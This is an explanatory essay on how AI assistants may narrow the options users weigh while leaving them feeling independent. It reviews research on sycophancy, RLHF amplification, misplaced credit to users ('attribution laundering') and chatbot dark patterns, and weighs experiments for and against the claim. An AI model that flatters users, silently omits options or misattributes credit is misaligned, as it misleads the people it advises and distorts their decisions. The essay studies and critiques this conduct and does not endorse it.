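# How AI assistants can narrow the options users consider while leaving them feeling independent

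## What it means to narrow a choice without seeming to

When someone asks an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude for help with a decision, it often lists a few options, gives points for and against each, and leaves the choice to the user. The user picks from that list and may never notice that there were other possibilities. An assistant narrows a choice when it presents a limited set of options or arguments as if it were complete. It can do this without saying anything false or pressuring the user, so the narrowing is easy to miss.

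### A job offer

In an invented exchange, a woman with a job offer from a larger company tells an assistant that she is leaning towards taking it and would like help deciding. The assistant gives her three options: accept the offer as is, accept and ask for a higher salary, or accept with a later start date. It lists two advantages and a drawback for each, and ends with "Which of these feels right to you? It's your decision."

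Every sentence in that reply could be true and every piece of advice sensible. But it leaves out that she could ask the company for two more weeks to think, use the offer to renegotiate her current job, or decline it.

Her initial leaning, before she consulted the assistant, was towards yes, and all three options are forms of yes. A person's consideration set is the options they actually weigh before choosing. When she started typing, hers may have been a vague choice between taking the job and not taking it. After the reply, it is more detailed but also smaller, because it no longer includes turning the job down.

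The grouping helps to hide this. She has to decide whether to take the job and, if so, on what terms. The assistant answered the second question but presented its answer as if it addressed the first. The three headings of equal size look like separate alternatives, but all three are ways of taking the job. Because plain acceptance comes first, the other two read as adjustments to it, and it becomes the default.

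The assistant's wording can also narrow a choice. Suppose it calls the new job "a step up" and the present one "your comfort zone". It could as accurately have called them "a team you don't know" and "a team that trusts you". A framing effect is a change in someone's judgement caused by how the same facts are described. In the classic experiments, people's choices between the same two medical programmes differed depending on whether the descriptions counted lives saved or lives lost.

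The criteria are easier to overlook. Suppose the advantages and drawbacks all concern pay, seniority and timing. These help her compare ways of accepting the new job, but they are poor criteria for comparing it with her old one, since she might also care about her colleagues, her job security or how hard it would be to come back. Because the table has no row for staying, it leaves out any reasons she has to stay.

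Finally, "Which of these feels right to you?" presupposes that she will choose one of the three options, all of which are acceptances. "It's your decision" is true, and she can still write back and ask about declining, but in context "decision" means a choice among those three.

Choice architecture is the general term for how someone selects, orders and words options and sets the defaults. The reply has a choice architecture even if nobody designed it. The reply also leaves the woman with a good deal of felt independence, the sense that she reached a conclusion by her own reasoning, because she read the points for and against, compared them and made up her mind.

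### Agreeing, describing favourably, leaving out

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to favour what the user already believes, wants or seems to lean towards more than the evidence warrants. The job-offer reply looks sycophantic, although the assistant never told the woman she was right. It helps to separate three things that people often confuse.

The assistant might just have agreed with her and said, "Take it, you'll do brilliantly." Such agreement is easy to see, and a sensible person can discount it. In *The Agreement Trap*, Parra-Orlandoni (2025) describes a nearly pure case from her own experience. She outlined three options to a chatbot, asked which made the most sense, and got emphatic encouragement for every one. The advice was useless, but she still had all three options and could see what had gone wrong.

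The assistant might instead have listed all six options but written warmly about accepting and flatly about the rest. Such favourable description can influence people, but the woman would still have seen the word "decline" and could have wondered why its paragraph was so dull.

An assistant's tone doesn't reveal whether it has left options out. It could list three ways of accepting in neutral prose, with careful drawbacks for each, and the user would have no more options to consider than if the prose were enthusiastic. Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou, who both work in scholarly publishing, make a similar argument about AI research assistants in a 2026 opinion piece for The Scholarly Kitchen. An assistant that has picked up a researcher's assumptions may let them shape its choice of evidence, caveats and even counterarguments, and making it less effusive doesn't fix that. They offer this as a concern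 from practice, not a measurement, but the reasoning seems right, since changing the tone doesn't add any options.

Put more plainly, an assistant can drop the flattery and go on listing only ways of saying yes.

Researchers who grade replies for sycophancy make the same distinction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, lists omission separately from explicit agreement. It also lists implicit agreement, which works through hedged language, "balanced" framing or leading questions, and unwarranted deference, where the assistant leaves a matter to the user's judgement when it ought to engage. In one of the study's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. The sycophantic reply mentions "various theories", calls the picture complex and still debated, and asks what the user would like to explore. It doesn't endorse the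 claim, but it fails to mention that the scientific consensus rejects it.

The job offer example most closely resembles what *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls accepting the user's framing. Someone who has had bad falls on a longboard, and has nearly been hit by a car, asks how to become more fearless. The model offers strategies for becoming fearless and doesn't mention the option of staying cautious. A human adviser does, answering that the fear is normal and worth keeping.

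But accepting a premise is often right, and the human advisers in that study did it more often than not. *FIGS* (2026), a later evaluation of sycophancy, varied the delivery of replies and found that the scorer for accepted framing gave high marks to correct replies as well. So staying within the user's question doesn't by itself make a reply a failure; someone also has to show that the question was too narrow.

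That is hard to judge from a single reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, consider a user who writes "I think X. What should I do?" and gets suggestions with no pushback on X, which is almost exactly the woman's situation. They accept that such a reply can be an implicit endorsement, but human annotators could not reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality, so the study's main measure counts only explicit verdicts. Yet on questions of opinion, sycophancy tends to be implicit. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), which examines the reasoning models write out before answering, finds that sycophantic reasoning shows up mainly as one-sidedness on subjective questions, and as invented facts and calculation errors on questions with a right answer.

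### Two conditions

Every list leaves something out, and most omissions are harmless. Narrowing counts as hidden here only if two conditions hold.

The first is that the limits of the set mattered to the choice. The test is whether the woman would have given the missing option serious weight if she had seen it. She loses little when the assistant leaves out renegotiation if her employer refused her a rise last week, but she may lose a lot if she has never thought of it. The option can matter even if she would have accepted the new job anyway, because she is likely to ask the new employer for more if she knows what her present one would pay to keep her.

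The second is that she believes the reasoning was her own. The same reply would have been a good answer if she had written that she had already decided to accept and wanted three ways of doing it. If she had read the three options in a recruiter's brochure, she would have expected the recruiter to leave out declining and would have considered that option herself.

Her belief is hard to shake because it is partly correct. She weighed the options herself, but she didn't draw up the list, and nothing prompted her to think of that as a separate task. Feeling independent isn't a sign that a choice was narrowed, because a person who has looked at all six courses also feels, rightly, that she decided for herself.

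### Why nobody has to intend it

Neither condition refers to what the assistant or its developer was trying to do. Ordinary training and ordinary brevity are enough.

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies and mark the one they prefer, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its replies score well with the reward model. If people tend to prefer replies that go along with them, the assistant can learn to go along with its users.

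The early evidence came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset of human preferences and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness. They then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the reply people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about six percentage points. More truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred in the same data.

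Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns such a preference into behaviour. Let r be the reward for a reply and β the strength with which training pushes towards high reward. In the idealised case, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr). Take any yes-or-no feature of a reply, and let p be the share of replies that had it before training. That share changes by

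p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among replies with the feature, m₀ is the average among those without it, and Z is the average over all replies. The feature spreads if m₁ is larger than m₀. Some made-up numbers show the size of the effect. If half the replies had the feature, each of them earns one unit more reward than the others, and β is 1, the share rises from 50% to 73%. If only 2% had it, the share rises to about 5%. Training of this kind strengthens a habit that the model already has.

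Shapira and colleagues apply the formula to agreement with false beliefs, but it holds for any feature of a reply, including "lists only ways of accepting". They did not measure rewards for lists of options. For false beliefs, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the correcting replies scored higher for most of them.

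They also point out that the bias need not favour one side. Raters may like a reply that supports accepting when the user leans towards accepting, and one that supports declining when she leans the other way. Collecting examples from both groups then teaches the model to follow the user's leaning rather than cancelling out the bias.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard tests had generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to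 like it. OpenAI wrote that it had not intended the behaviour, which is easy to believe given the sequence of events.

More recent work suggests that the preference explanation is incomplete. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies in three sets of human preferences and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement occurred where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap reached 23.4 points in votes from an open chatbot-comparison site, while it was slightly negative in the set with the smallest overall gap. The preference for agreement seems to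 depend a great deal on who rates the replies and what instructions they receive.

Some of the tendency also appears before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of small open models at each stage of their training. After the stage in which a model learns from example replies, every one already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models that had only learned to predict text already shifted their answers towards a claim in the prompt, but that dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent until later training.

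The woman in the example stated her leaning at the start and never objected, so her case resembles the first behaviour more than the second. The resemblance is loose, because Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with correct answers, and both studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Still, better preference ratings alone might not put declining back on her list.

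An assistant can also pick up a leaning the user never states in the conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A stored note that she has been unhappy at work might have the same effect as "I'm leaning towards taking it" had in the example.

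Even an assistant with no sycophancy would have to omit some options to keep its replies short. The example has six courses of action, so a reply with room for three must drop three. There are 20 ways to pick three from six, and only one of them gives the three ways of accepting. An assistant that picked at random would produce that list one time in twenty, so a single such reply is weak evidence of bias. The evidence would be much stronger if the assistant kept omitting options the user was leaning against. An observer can check this only with a list of reasonable options from a source other than the assistant.

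## The case that assistants narrow thinking unnoticed

The woman with the job offer sees a reply that looks finished and a text box underneath it, but she has no separate list to check the reply against. Some critics think most users are usually in her position. They say assistants keep narrowing what people think about, and people don't notice because they feel in charge of the conversation. These critics blame different things, and the broadest complaint is about the chat format.

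### One answer that looks complete

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that the chatbot format takes choices away from people while seeming to give them more. They grant that it seems at first to offer great freedom, because a user can ask for almost anything in her own words and regenerate a reply she dislikes. But they judge a user's agency by how broad a choice she gets, whether she can see how an answer came about, and whether she can contest it, and they think chatbots do badly on all three.

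Ghosh and colleagues compare chatbots with search engines. Someone who searches for advice about a job offer gets a page of links, perhaps one on negotiating, one on turning an offer down politely and one by somebody who regrets moving. The links may be poor, but the page shows that several people have written about the question and that they differ. A chatbot usually gives one response, which reads like an objective answer even though what it includes and emphasises reflects choices that the user can't see. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that users are "unknowingly funneled towards popular perspectives". Other perspectives are hard to find in the answer, and the user has no sign that they exist.

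They expect the popular perspective to prevail because AI companies train their models on similar data, tune them in similar ways and use similar architectures. They cite a study by Jiang and colleagues in which models of different sizes and from different companies all gave one of the same two answers when asked for a metaphor for time. If assistants overlook the same options, asking a second assistant is a weaker check than asking a second friend. But agreement on a common metaphor doesn't show that models advising on a career decision would all leave out "decline the offer".

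The emphasis on a single answer can mislead, because the argument is better read as being about whether an answer seems complete than about how many options it gives. The job-offer reply was a single answer, but it contained three options, all of them ways of accepting. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that chatbots give several perspectives or solutions when a question is subjective or has more than one good approach. That helps only if the perspectives differ on something that matters to the user. Three ways of accepting would satisfy a rule that only asked for several.

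The argument that assistants narrow thinking also fits poorly with the complaint that they are sycophantic. A sycophantic assistant moves towards what the user thinks, while the assistant that Ghosh and colleagues describe moves towards what most people think. The two effects add up when the user already leans towards a popular choice, but they oppose each other when he wants to leave a secure job to keep bees. In that case, the conventional answer may be the one that reminds him he has a mortgage to pay. Both effects can reduce the options a user considers, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

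Ghosh and colleagues also object to how chatbots end their replies. A chatbot rarely signals that its answer is open to dispute, and it often closes with a question offering several next steps, such as "Shall I draft your acceptance email, or work out what salary to ask for?" The woman gets a real choice, but both options treat the earlier answer as settled. They argue that this creates an illusion of agency, because the cooperative question-and-answer format hides her option to challenge the previous reply.

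She can type "what about saying no?" at any time. Ghosh and colleagues answer that this leaves the work to her, since she has to suspect that an option is missing and word her question so that it gets a different answer. Even then, the second reply may not differ much from the first. Their answer is fair for options she has never thought of, since she can't ask about them by name, but weaker for declining, which she knew about before she started typing. She could also ask "what have I missed?", which takes no special skill.

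In their position paper, they draw on other people's research and call for work on which interfaces help people contest an answer. They ran no experiment on closing questions.

### Crediting the user with the assistant's work

Another worry is what *Dead Cognitions* (Tuor, 2026) calls attribution laundering, in which the model does the substantial intellectual work and then credits the user with it. The signs are phrases such as "building on your insight", "as you noted" or "you raised a key point", placed before a conclusion the user had not reached.

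Tuor thinks misplaced credit is harder to catch than ordinary flattery. A user who is told "great question!" may know that the question was mediocre. Misplaced credit is more believable because she was there for the whole conversation and typed the prompts. The text also appears faster than she can assess it, so she is left with a general impression of having taken part in a good discussion.

His main example is a pair of replies to a muddled prompt. He doesn't supply the prompt, so suppose the woman writes that the new job pays more, but the decision is really about whether she is still learning, or maybe she is just tired of the commute. One reply begins, "I think you may be conflating two separate issues", and offers to disentangle them. The other begins, "You're touching on a really important tension here", and offers to draw out what she is "getting at".

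The rest of the two replies could be identical. After the first opening, she knows that she had treated two things as one and that the assistant separated them, so she can ask whether it did so correctly. After the second, the distinction looks to her like one she had already half seen and the assistant only tidied up. Tuor calls this a lie about attribution, because the user in his example wasn't getting at anything coherent.

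If the woman thinks the assistant narrowed her problem to learning versus commuting, she may wonder what else it could have picked out. She has less reason to wonder if she thinks she narrowed it herself. Tuor goes further, holding that a user who believes a chatbot is telling her what to do keeps some critical distance, while one who believes she reached the conclusion herself keeps none.

He then argues that training will make the habit worse. The people who compare replies for reinforcement learning spend a few seconds on each pair, and the second reply is warmer and more flattering. He predicts that raters will choose it "almost every time", so the model will learn to produce more like it. The raters can't correct this because the same phrases mislead them. Users overestimate their own contribution, find the tool valuable and use it more.

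*Dead Cognitions* is an essay Tuor wrote with Claude, which the title page lists as co-author, and it reports no data. He didn't show the two replies to any raters. "Almost every time" also looks too high compared with the modest overall preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured. Raters might care much more about credit than agreement, but that would need evidence. The weaker claim, that raters somewhat favour phrases that give credit, is plausible and would be enough for training to spread them.

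Tuor's essay uses coloured text to mark which ideas were his and which were Claude's, and an appendix lists his prompts. In one, he tells Claude that the draft's claims about reinforcement learning are too strong and that training on example conversations may also contribute. He says Claude did the literature review. The reference list misattributes Shapira and colleagues' paper on how training amplifies sycophancy.

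### "Just a tool"

Users may also feel independent because they think of the assistant as just a tool. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) describes an "illusion of control". Users do write the prompt, can stop or regenerate the reply, and make the final decision. But according to Bertina and Shakeri, the model still strongly influences how users frame the problem, which options stand out and which criteria they consider.

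The woman controls whether to take the advice but pays less attention to what it is about. Bertina and Shakeri add that chatbots create an illusion of neutrality by writing in an encyclopaedic tone and often presenting an answer as a summary of existing perspectives. A human adviser's age, job or background might prompt her to ask where the advice was coming from, but a chatbot has no comparable visible traits.

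Bertina and Shakeri's evidence covers only part of this argument. They cite research in which people gave a lot of weight to algorithmic advice even when they knew it was sometimes wrong, including an experiment where people relied too heavily on an algorithm's suggestions in a word-association task. Those findings concern accepting a recommendation. They cite nothing for the further claim about framing, options and criteria, and they say in general terms that much of their argument goes beyond what studies have tested.

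Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) give this view more concrete examples in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties organisation in Washington. A dark pattern is an interface feature that tricks or steers people against their own interests. The researchers gathered existing lists of dark patterns from websites, games and other technology, kept the patterns that could apply to chatbots, and worked out what each would look like there. Most of the resulting 37 patterns concern privacy, emotional attachment or money, but a handful concern limited or loaded choices.

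What Joshi and colleagues call selective framing comes closest to narrowing. It means stressing some information while playing down or omitting the rest. A chatbot can mislead this way without making anything up, and can suggest that a question has one simple answer when it doesn't. They connect selective framing with sycophancy, since an assistant that favours the user's opinion will tend to leave out the case against it. They accept that no reply can cover every perspective and that some shouldn't try.

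Other patterns keep every option available but steer users toward one. Under "reduced friction", Joshi and colleagues describe a ChatGPT pop-up that suggests taking a break. "Keep chatting" is on a large black button, while the option to leave is small plain text reading "This was helpful". "Bad defaults" are preselected settings that suit the company, such as permission to train on the user's conversations. These examples concern the product's controls more than its advice. The same techniques could steer users within a list of advice, but this is an inference.

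Joshi and colleagues also compare the closing question with the endless scrolling of social media, because follow-up suggestions and teasers keep people in the conversation longer than they meant to stay. Ghosh and colleagues object to it because it steers people away from the previous answer. A follow-up could have one of these effects without the other. For example, "Would you like to hear the case for declining?" would keep the woman talking but also widen her choice.

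Joshi and colleagues define these patterns by their effect on users, whether or not anyone intended it, which fits the account of how narrowing can arise from ordinary training. But their catalogue doesn't show how common any pattern is. They found their examples in news reports and by trying out prompts, and they call them indicative. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) on AI chatbots found little scientific evidence so far of general causal links between design features and emotional or relational harms, although it noted growing evidence of correlation. Those harms are different from narrowed choices, but a list of design features doesn't prove that people's choices have narrowed either.

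### The argument in steps

None of these authors sets the whole case out formally. Put together, it runs roughly as follows.

1. On many questions that people bring to assistants, the reply leaves out options or arguments that the user would have taken seriously. (Empirical.)
2. The reply gives no sign that anything is missing. (Empirical.)
3. Users who see no such sign mostly don't go looking. (Empirical.)
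4. They come away believing that the conclusion was their own work. (Empirical.)
5. If someone or something else has limited a person's options in a way that mattered, and she doesn't know it, she has chosen less freely than she thinks. (A claim about what free choice requires, which no experiment could settle.)

Therefore, people who decide with an assistant's help often choose less freely than they feel they do.

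The claims about what replies omit and why users don't look further come mostly from Ghosh and colleagues. Tuor's essay is relevant only to whom users credit for the conclusion. If he is wrong about misplaced credit, users might still overrate their own part, either for the reason Bertina and Shakeri give or because they made the choice.

Some of the four empirical claims are much harder to test than others. Anyone with a sample of replies can count how many include a note that the list is partial. Testing whether the missing options mattered is harder, because it requires a separate list of options and people willing to say which ones they would have considered. Formal models of selected evidence are relevant to whether omissions mislead when everything stated is true, and experiments on awareness are relevant to what users believe about their own part in the decision.

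All four claims also have to hold in the same conversation. A reply with a large gap does little harm if the user spots the gap. If each claim held independently in 80% of conversations, all four would hold in about 41%. If each held in 50%, all four would hold in about 6%. These percentages are made up, and the claims probably aren't independent, since a reply that looks complete also discourages people from looking further. But whether the conclusion can say "often" depends on numbers that none of these authors has.

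### Courtesy, or an accurate acknowledgement

The obvious weak point in Tuor's part of the case is that "building on your insight" may just be good manners. Teachers and colleagues say such things all the time, and most adults don't take them as claims about who thought of what. The credit may also be deserved. The woman did mention both learning and the commute, and an assistant can't disentangle two issues unless she has raised them. Tuor concedes that she raised both, even in the blunt reply about conflating them.

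His own prompts support the objection. The essay's central idea, that a chatbot can subliminally convince people they contributed more than they did, is in the second message he typed. If Claude had answered "building on your insight", it would have been right. When he asked Claude to mark their contributions honestly, he found mistakes in both directions. Claude had failed to credit him with the colour coding, which was his idea, and had credited him with spotting the gap in the literature, which he said Claude had done. This is only one conversation, but a habit of flattering the user would not explain the first mistake.

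In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such credit is accurate. They gave models short factual questions along with an answer suggested by the user, and told them to end with a line naming any supplied information they had relied on. Then they asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if a model gave the suggested answer after seeing it, but at most once in the four tries without it. They counted it as making no difference if the model did not adopt the suggested answer, or also gave it in at least three of the four tries without the suggestion. An accurate model would credit the user only when the suggestion was influential.

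Nine of the eleven frontier models credited the user in only 1–31% of the cases where the suggestion was influential, which is the opposite of what Tuor describes. The other two credited the user more often, GPT-5.5 in 55% of influential cases and 23% of the rest, and GPT-5 mini in 71% and 65%. The researchers used trivia-style questions and asked the models for a credit line, so the figures don't measure how often an assistant says "as you noted" undeservedly in a long conversation about someone's career. But they are evidence against excessive credit being a general habit of current models.

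Someone who holds the narrowing view can still reply that courtesy is harmless only if users can discount it, which requires them to tell deserved credit from undeserved credit. GPT-5 mini credits the user's suggestion 71% of the time when it mattered and 65% of the time when it didn't, so she can learn almost nothing about her own part from being credited.

An assistant can also mislead a user by giving her too little credit for an idea. Suppose the woman suggests that salary is the real issue, and the assistant agrees only because she suggested it. If it doesn't tell her that, she seems to have a second opinion when the assistant has only repeated hers. Zhou and colleagues note that, in general, an answer adds no evidence when the model gives it only because the user did. This kind of misattribution supports the narrowing view more strongly than Tuor's does, and it was more common in this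 test.

Neither mistake is inevitable. Zhou and colleagues retrained four open models on the models' own answers, changing only the final credit line to match what the test had shown. They averaged accuracy over the two kinds of case, so guessing would score 50%. On their test questions, accuracy rose from 49–80% before training to 85–90% after.

But more accurate credit might do little for the woman's choice. If she had told the assistant that learning mattered most to her, "as you said, this is about learning" would be true. She still wouldn't have drawn up the three ways of accepting, and being rightly credited with the criterion could make her less likely to think about those options. This preserves the wider argument but somewhat weakens Tuor's, because the problem would then be that the credit distracts her from the options, whether or not it is false.

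## The case that assistants broaden thinking despite flattery

Part of the narrowing argument implies that people whose assistant gives them mostly reasons for what they already favour should end up further in that direction than people who decide alone. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared these two groups across 30 kinds of decision. The chatbot gave people mostly reasons that supported their initial leaning, yet on average they moved away from it.

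The economists Conlon and Schwardmann accept that assistants are sycophantic. They argue that a sycophantic assistant still tells people things they hadn't considered, and that this usually affects people's choices more than the flattery does.

### Thirty decisions

In March 2026 the researchers recruited 1,510 American adults online and gave each person ten of the 30 decisions at random. They took the decisions from an earlier research project, which kept them from choosing tasks that suited a particular result. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on what the person wanted, such as how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Most of the decisions involved real money.

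After reading a task, participants said which of two choices they leaned toward. For the $3, the choices were "send little or nothing" and "send a substantial amount". On about a third of the tasks, they then went straight to their final decision. On another third, they first talked to a baseline chatbot meant to resemble products like ChatGPT. On the rest, the chatbot had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Each conversation opened with a message that already stated the participant's leaning, which the participant could edit, and lasted two and a half to four minutes.

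To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations, each favouring one side of a decision. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, record which ones the chatbot raised, and checked a sample of its ratings against human ones. The baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's side. It also tended to agree with and flatter people in all 30 tasks.

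Conlon and Schwardmann's main outcome was the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices in a task are spread). Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. After a baseline chat, people who had leaned towards a higher number chose 0.11 lower than they otherwise would have, and people who had leaned towards a lower number chose 0.10 higher. Together these shifts narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth.

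The two groups moved closer in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was statistically significant in only ten, even by a lenient standard. They moved significantly apart in one, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee. The effect did not differ reliably between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

The 0.22 figure may be somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offered only two choices, so someone who already favoured one could switch to the other but could not favour the first more strongly. Random changes of mind would therefore tend to bring the groups together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with how sure people were, the overall effect fell to 0.14, which is still clearly different from zero and is probably the safer estimate.

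### Why flattery didn't win

The extra instruction made the chatbot much more one-sided, raising the share of considerations on the participant's side to 77%. The moderating effect almost disappeared, with the gap between the two groups only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chat, a difference that could easily be chance. So sycophancy pushed people towards their initial leaning, but even the more sycophantic chatbot didn't leave them further apart than people who had decided alone.

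The more flattering chatbot moved people less far from their leaning, which also counts against the idea that people recognize flattery and react against it. If they did, that chatbot should have moved them further.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the baseline chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. In one task, three strangers each had $3 and could put any of it into a shared fund, which grew by a fifth before they split it equally. One participant who was leaning towards contributing little talked to the baseline chatbot. It said holding back was tempting but that everyone would end up with less if they all reasoned that way. When the participant explained the rules, it calculated that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the giver. The participant put in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning talked to the more sycophantic chatbot, which said that past experience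 of ungenerous people was a valuable guide. This participant put in nothing. Nobody knows what either would have done alone, but the first chatbot gave an argument against the participant's leaning, while the second mostly offered reassurance.

An opposing argument may have more effect than a supporting one because the person is less likely to have thought of it. Someone who wants to keep her $3 has probably already noticed that strangers can be selfish, so hearing it again changes little. This could explain why a conversation with 62% of its considerations supporting her view still moves her away from it. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that a little validation may make people more willing to listen, and that people may discount a chatbot's praise as they discount an advertisement's. Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

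It does offer some evidence that information mattered. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a baseline chat. Across tasks, the balance of arguments predicted the effect on choices better than the chatbot's agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. The effect was no larger on tasks where people spent longer deciding, so extra thinking time probably doesn't explain it.

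### An unexpected result

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result. About 85% expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart. Only six predicted both that the baseline chatbot would bring choices together and that sycophancy would work against this. So experts did not already think sycophancy was harmless in these tasks.

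The result would matter less if the baseline chatbot, which ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, were unusually low in sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by sending the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but 65% were less sycophantic than the baseline, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy rose only slightly across models released since 2024, and the rise could have been chance.

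The comparison used only each model's first reply, and the models were instructed to keep replies to about two sentences, which leaves little room for a list that looks complete. People who ask for career advice often get much longer replies, with headings and a list of options.

### Chatbots as a remedy for biased decisions

If chatbots supply considerations that people neglect, they might also correct well-known errors of judgement. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public policy, tested this in a trial with 3,793 British and American adults. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compares people who had no AI with three groups who had a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. The first group could choose whether to use it, the second had to message it before answering, and the third had to message a version that asked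 questions to prompt reflection instead of giving answers.

The chatbot that people had to consult, and that gave direct advice, reduced three of the four biases. In one scenario, a volunteer had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and was then offered a better room for free. Without AI, people were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel if they had already made a nonrefundable payment of $300 rather than $30. With the chatbot's advice, the difference was 16 points. In another scenario, a taxi driver had taken the more reliable of two routes to the airport. A single bad journey raised the share of people who would switch to the worse route by 32 points without AI and by 10 with it. The chatbot also greatly reduced the effect of an irrelevant number on people's estimates of daily births in the United States.

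The chatbot strengthened the fourth bias. People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that added the print edition. Half of them also saw a decoy, the print edition alone for the same price as the full package. Adding the decoy cut the share choosing the cheap subscription by about 10 percentage points without AI and by about 30 with the chatbot's advice. When BIT staff tried the scenario, the chatbot correctly explained that the decoy pushes people towards the expensive package, then called that package the most logical choice.

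This failure is directly relevant to narrowing because a decoy is a form of choice architecture. The chatbot recognised the decoy but still compared the options in the way the decoy encouraged. Its advice didn't prompt people to set the decoy aside and ask whether they wanted a printed magazine at all.

The benefits also didn't carry over when BIT took the chatbot away and gave everyone new scenarios about gym membership and a cinema ticket. People who had used it showed the same biases as everyone else. One short session may be too little to teach a habit, but the result suggests that the chatbot improved people's answers without changing how they approached the next problem. The chatbot that asked questions, which left more of the thinking to the user, didn't significantly reduce any of the four biases, though it made people's answers to a pair of moral dilemmas more consistent.

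The groups that had to use the chatbot also lost far more participants. About 94% of the group without AI finished the trial, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the direct chatbot and 65% of those who had to consult the reflective one. BIT calculated that, under worst-case assumptions about who left, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse. The trial is promising evidence that direct advice can reduce particular errors, but it is weaker evidence than it appears from the headline numbers.

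### Both ends of the scale on the screen

Suppose the woman with the job offer had taken part in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. She would have clicked "leaning towards accepting" or "leaning towards declining", talked to a chatbot, and then made her final choice on a screen that showed both options. Even if the chatbot had talked only about ways of accepting, she would still have seen the option to decline when she made her choice, but at home she has no such screen.

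So the experiment can show movement along a scale, but not whether the assistant left out an option that the scale didn't include. Asking for two more weeks, or using the offer to renegotiate her present job, would not fall anywhere between accepting and declining. The researchers fixed the options before the chatbot wrote anything. They didn't ask participants which other courses of action they had considered, and for many of the tasks the question would have made little sense.

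The two groups moved closer together, which also fits one version of the narrowing argument. If chatbots steer everyone towards the same popular answers, as Ghosh and colleagues fear, people who start on opposite sides will end up closer together. This result is good evidence against the fear that sycophancy drives people apart, but it doesn't show whether the groups converged because they had considered more or because they had heard similar advice.

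Some of the baseline chatbot's replies suggest how that could happen. It proposed contributing 40–50% to the shared fund as a "middle-ground option". If it often proposed compromises to both sides, their choices would converge even if they learned nothing. This is probably not the whole explanation, because accuracy also improved, but Conlon and Schwardmann could measure accuracy in only seven of the 30 tasks.

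Their evidence on confidence is harder to interpret. After a baseline chat, people became more certain that they had made the right choice for themselves, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that people found the chat informative, and say that it improved subjective decisions. But someone who had been steered without noticing could also feel more certain. One participant was leaning towards keeping most of the $1,000 in savings when the chatbot suggested an 80/20 split. The participant agreed that this felt much better and put exactly $200 in the stock fund. The participant took that amount from the chatbot, though it may have suited them perfectly well.

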